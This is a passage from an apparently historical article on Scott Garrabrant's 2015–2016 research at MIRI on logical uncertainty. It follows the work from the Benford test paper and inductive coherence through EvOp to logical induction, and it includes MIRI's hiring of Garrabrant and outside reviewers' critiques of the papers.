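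Demski's prior, for all its faults, gives such sentences definite and coherent probabilities. The paper ends by asking whether one machine could have both virtues:

- Can a machine pass the generalised Benford test and also converge to some probability on every sentence?
- Can it do so with limits that are coherent?

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why it is feasible but hard for a program to both pass the Benford test and have a coherent limit. The test depends only on the probabilities of provable and disprovable sentences, while the choice of a coherent limit depends only on the probabilities of undecidable ones, so the two requirements never conflict. But no program can tell in general which sentences are undecidable, so it cannot simply use one method for those and another for the rest.

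Another difficulty is that the algorithm stops at the first unsettled sentence. It does this because, if true sentences in some class tend to have shorter proofs than false ones have disproofs, skipping the unsettled cases would count too many true ones. But a single undecidable sentence then ends the count permanently. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant writes that every method he knew of for passing the test relied on stopping this way, and that this seemed to interfere with coherence. The post proposes a test in which some of the sentences are undecidable. If a fraction p of the sentences are provable and a fraction q disprovable, the probabilities should end up between p and 1 − q. Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that could do this, and he proved that the more natural requirement, a limit of p/(p + q), is impossible to meet. Logical induction, the theory he developed in 2016, answered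 both of the paper's questions.

In August 2015 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy showed that a different framework passes a similar test, so passing did not depend on the construction that Garrabrant thought so ugly. Kosoy's "optimal predictor schemes" belong to average-case complexity, the study of how hard a problem is on typical inputs. A comment under *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* outlines the argument. Irreducible patterns have a natural counterpart in that theory, and a theorem about the calibration of these predictors implies that they pass.

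### The paper

Garrabrant drafted the paper in public, in a forum series that began at the end of May 2015 and carried a notice that it was a paper he was trying to write. MIRI funded the research and issued the paper as one of its technical reports. It released the finished version on 30 September with an announcement, *New paper*.

The paper has six authors. Scott Garrabrant listed affiliations with UCLA and MIRI, Demski with MIRI and USC, and Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd with UCLA. Joanna Garrabrant and George Koleszarik listed none.

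In June 2016 MIRI added that AGI-16, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, had accepted the paper. Demski had published the 2012 prior in the same conference series. The AGI-16 version has a seventh author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley. It omits several proofs for lack of space and adds a plainer explanation of the algorithm. It also states the method's main drawback, which is that, unlike earlier approaches, it is not designed to satisfy the axioms of probability in the limit.

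The conference took place in New York from 16 to 19 July 2016. Lloyd presented the paper there on behalf of MIRIxLosAngeles, according to a MIRI newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

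## From contractor to full-time researcher, March to December 2015

In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the Benford test, and he expected writing it up to be a chore. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he asked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for a summer job turning it into a paper. He became a MIRI contractor instead.

The request was well timed. In its review of 2014, published the same month, MIRI wrote that it was beginning to pay "particularly productive MIRIx participants" for part-time remote research. The review doesn't name these participants, but Garrabrant fits the description. It also lists him and Demski among the previous year's visiting researchers.

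In May, a year after the first Los Angeles research day, Garrabrant went to his first MIRI workshop. The schedule included time for writing posts for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had just launched. Garrabrant made these posts a major part of how he kept himself motivated while he did research and wrote the paper. He used them for unfinished work too. The series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* contains a definition that he replaced within weeks and an open problem that he invited readers to solve with no background beyond the post itself. (The introduction to the series now carries a date in August 2015, but one of the comments under it is from May, so he must have posted it by then.)

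### A conjecture about counterfactuals

The May workshop was about decision theory. To choose an action, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each of the alternatives. If the agent is a computer program, logic already determines which action it will take. A statement that it takes a different action is then false, and in logic a false statement implies everything. Garrabrant proposed an informal way to pick out the sensible consequences. If "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is what would have happened if A had been true.

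Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a version of it in which an agent has two possible actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would yield 10.

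Since arithmetic is consistent, action 1 would pay 10. But arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets more than 0. Then arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10. Arithmetic can confirm this, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The supposition is therefore consistent with arithmetic.
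3. So arithmetic together with the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the supposition is false.

Arithmetic has no proof of the opposite implication, so the conjecture gives the wrong answer. If the agent considers only proofs up to a certain length, both implications become provable, and the wrong one has a much shorter proof. Eisenstat traced the problem to the second step, which reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that caused it. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a repaired conjecture from a later workshop. This version measures proofs from premises that include the consistency of arithmetic, and Eisenstat refuted it too.

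### Inductive coherence

While working on the Benford paper, Garrabrant adjusted the framework to fit both his algorithm and the Demski prior. He next wanted a single program that would pass the Benford test and become coherent in the limit. He hoped this would force him to find something less ugly than the algorithm he had.

In July he attended the first MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which lasted three weeks, and there he defined an intermediate goal that the forum posts call "uniform coherence". *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gave a first definition on 14 August and a better one about two weeks later. MIRI later renamed uniform coherence "inductive coherence", and its announcement of the resulting paper points to the second post for the definition.

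The definition is meant to make a program's probabilities reasonable before they reach their limit. Suppose a computation f(n) outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The sentences "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 long before the program has had time to compute f(n).

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, consider a program that revises its probabilities in stages. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability it gives φ at stage n. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if some program lists it and reaches the nth sentence within a time polynomial in n. Then M is inductively coherent if

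- Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction,
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence φₙ is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next, and
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

As in the Benford test, the sentence changes at every stage, and the proofs may get longer much faster than the program can find them.

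These conditions imply more than they state explicitly. If every φₙ is a theorem, using ⊥ for both of the other sequences in the third condition shows that Mₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. If the sentences φₙ are mutually exclusive, their probabilities must approach 0. Let ψₙ be "at least one of the first n is true". Each ψₙ implies the next, so its probability converges, and the amount that each new sentence adds must approach 0. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is also quickly computable, so an inductively coherent program is coherent in the limit as well.

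The second forum definition differs slightly in not mentioning quick computation. It uses the sentence a machine has most recently finished writing, so a slow machine's patterns get more time. The paper's version also covers slow machines, because repeating each sentence until the next one is ready produces a quickly computable sequence.

### Fallenstein's proof

In July, Garrabrant didn't know whether any program could be inductively coherent. A couple of months later, Benja Fallenstein showed that a modified Demski prior is inductively coherent. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the result came out of discussions with Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor but was "primarily due to Benja". Taylor joined MIRI's research staff that August.

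The modified prior draws random programs instead of single sentences, and each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The process accepts or rejects each list as a whole, using the same consistency test as before. At stage n, the computable version draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and searches for proofs of contradiction up to length 2ⁿ.

The third condition is the hard part. One possible program prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for every n. All its sentences are theorems, so only a previously accepted program that is inconsistent with the axioms could block it. With enough time the process detects and rejects such programs, so at late stages it almost certainly accepts this one. It also draws very short programs that print only φₙ, only "not φₙ", and so on, because specifying n takes only about log n bits and there are 2ⁿ draws. It therefore accepts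 either the sentence or its negation for each of the three. Since it has already accepted that exactly one is true and its consistency check catches simple contradictions, it accepts exactly one of them in nearly every run, so the three probabilities add up to nearly 1.

In the paper's conclusion, the authors conceded that none of this gives a reason to assign a 10 percent probability to a distant digit of π being 7. They did not yet know how to reconcile their framework with the Benford paper's.

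### Sleeping experts

At a seminar in Berkeley in November, Garrabrant presented a much cleaner way to pass the Benford test. The method combines many hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences. Any hypothesis may "sleep", or give no probability, on a particular day. It can therefore specialise in one kind of sentence, which the programs in the failed Solomonoff approach could not do.

Around December he devised a stronger version of the test, which the new algorithm failed. He solved the stronger version in January 2016 using a lemma that Taylor had proved for something else, and they began a paper. This was probably *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor. It treats the problem as forecasting a series of outcomes that arrive later and later, as the results of ever larger computations do.

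Long delays make it hard to tell who is forecasting well. In the paper's example, forecasters predict a fair coin flip once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and learn each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 points per prediction under squared error. A rival who always forecasts heads with certainty loses 0 or 1. If the first three flips are tails, the rival has lost 111 points and the sensible forecaster about 28. If the fourth is heads, the rival's loss stays at 111 while the sensible forecaster's rises to about 278, and the lead can keep changing hands forever.

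The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions made after the result of the previous compared prediction is known, so each coin flip counts once. It rates every forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival, with some allowance for simplicity, and follows the one whose worst comparison is least bad. Like the sleeping hypotheses, forecasters may abstain. If a forecaster makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to the same values. However, the proof is about random outcomes. The outputs of computations are fixed, and the researchers knew of no satisfactory definition of what it means for them to look random to forecasters with limited computing time.

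### The job offer

In its December newsletter, MIRI (2015) announced that Garrabrant was joining its full-time research team that month. He was the fourth full-time researcher it had hired that year. In a review of 2015, Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that the six summer workshops and the fellows programme MIRI had held "directly resulted in" job offers to two attendees, Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász.

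Garrabrant's history gives no reason for the offer and doesn't contradict Bourgon. But MIRI was already paying Garrabrant when the summer events began, and Bourgon's review mentions that he had worked as a paid research associate before joining full time. The events may well have led to his move from contractor to full-time researcher, but they can't explain how MIRI found him.

Money probably mattered as well. MIRI's plans for growth depended on its summer fundraiser, which brought in $632,011, more than any of its previous fundraisers. Afterwards MIRI sped up hiring and turned its research associates, who had mostly been unpaid, into paid staff at other institutions.

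### A market that no gambler can beat

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant saw that his two goals were special cases of a single one. A sentence's probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. If a program keeps pricing Benford sentences at 0.25, a gambler can buy every ticket and collect about 0.301 per ticket on average. If its prices for φ and "not φ" settle at 0.4 each, another gambler can buy both tickets for 0.8, and one of them must be worth 1. So a program meets both goals if no gambler who starts with limited wealth, sees each day's prices and chooses when to bet can win without limit.

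Taylor was the first to point out that it helps to consider only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices. On the day of the discovery, Taylor and Garrabrant proved that a program can set prices that no such gambler can exploit, and that resisting these gamblers is enough to pass the Benford test and have a coherent limit. This answered both questions at the end of the Benford paper. They spent most of the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time MIRI was unsure whether to publish it. *Logical Induction* appeared in September 2016.

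This makes MIRI's April announcement odd. It presented the inductive coherence and EvOp papers as solutions to two halves of logical uncertainty and left open whether one algorithm could solve both, even though MIRI had known the answer for two months if Garrabrant's dates are right.

Logical induction did not provide the simple updating rule that he and Demski had looked for in 2014. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, acknowledges that the way its algorithm revises beliefs is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account may exist.

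### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. These included both of Garrabrant's papers that MIRI had announced in April, but not the Benford paper. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that most of the reviewers were unimpressed with those two.

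One outside reviewer of the inductive coherence paper thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason why these conditions were the right ones. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and someone who stopped it early couldn't tell how close the current probability was to its final value. The reviewer, who had glanced at other MIRI papers, wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". Another reviewer wanted natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't.

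An internal reviewer praised the writing but questioned the work's relevance to safety. The reviewer argued that a system that misses some patterns could be safe if it is suitably uncertain, while an inductively coherent one could be confidently wrong about anything as long as it eventually corrected itself. The reviewer was more interested in MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning, and thought this might lead to something more exciting.

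The EvOp paper fared worse. One reviewer found several gaps in the main proof. For example, the argument conditions on the length of a sequence of test predictions, but that length depends on later observations and so reveals something about the future. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write them up correctly. Another reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive them "in a day or two".

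In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own". MIRI was interested because the obvious methods for the two goals conflicted, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. Soares defended the doubly exponential running time as progress, because existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all. He agreed that the paper lacked natural examples and supplied one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and the original Demski prior treats them as independent, so it gives probability zero to their all being true together. In the modified prior, a single program can print the whole list.

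This defence is reasonable, but it relies almost entirely on logical induction, which the reviewers were not asked to judge, so their criticisms of the two papers still hold.

### Others from MIRIx

MIRI also took on other MIRIx participants besides Garrabrant. Demski became a paid research associate in 2015. James Cook's contract, which MIRI mentioned in its March review, was to look after the MIRIx programme and help it grow. Eisenstat, who had refuted both versions of the counterfactual conjecture, came from the MIRIx group in Waterloo, Canada, and later worked for MIRI.

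MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. By 2024 it had closed the programme.
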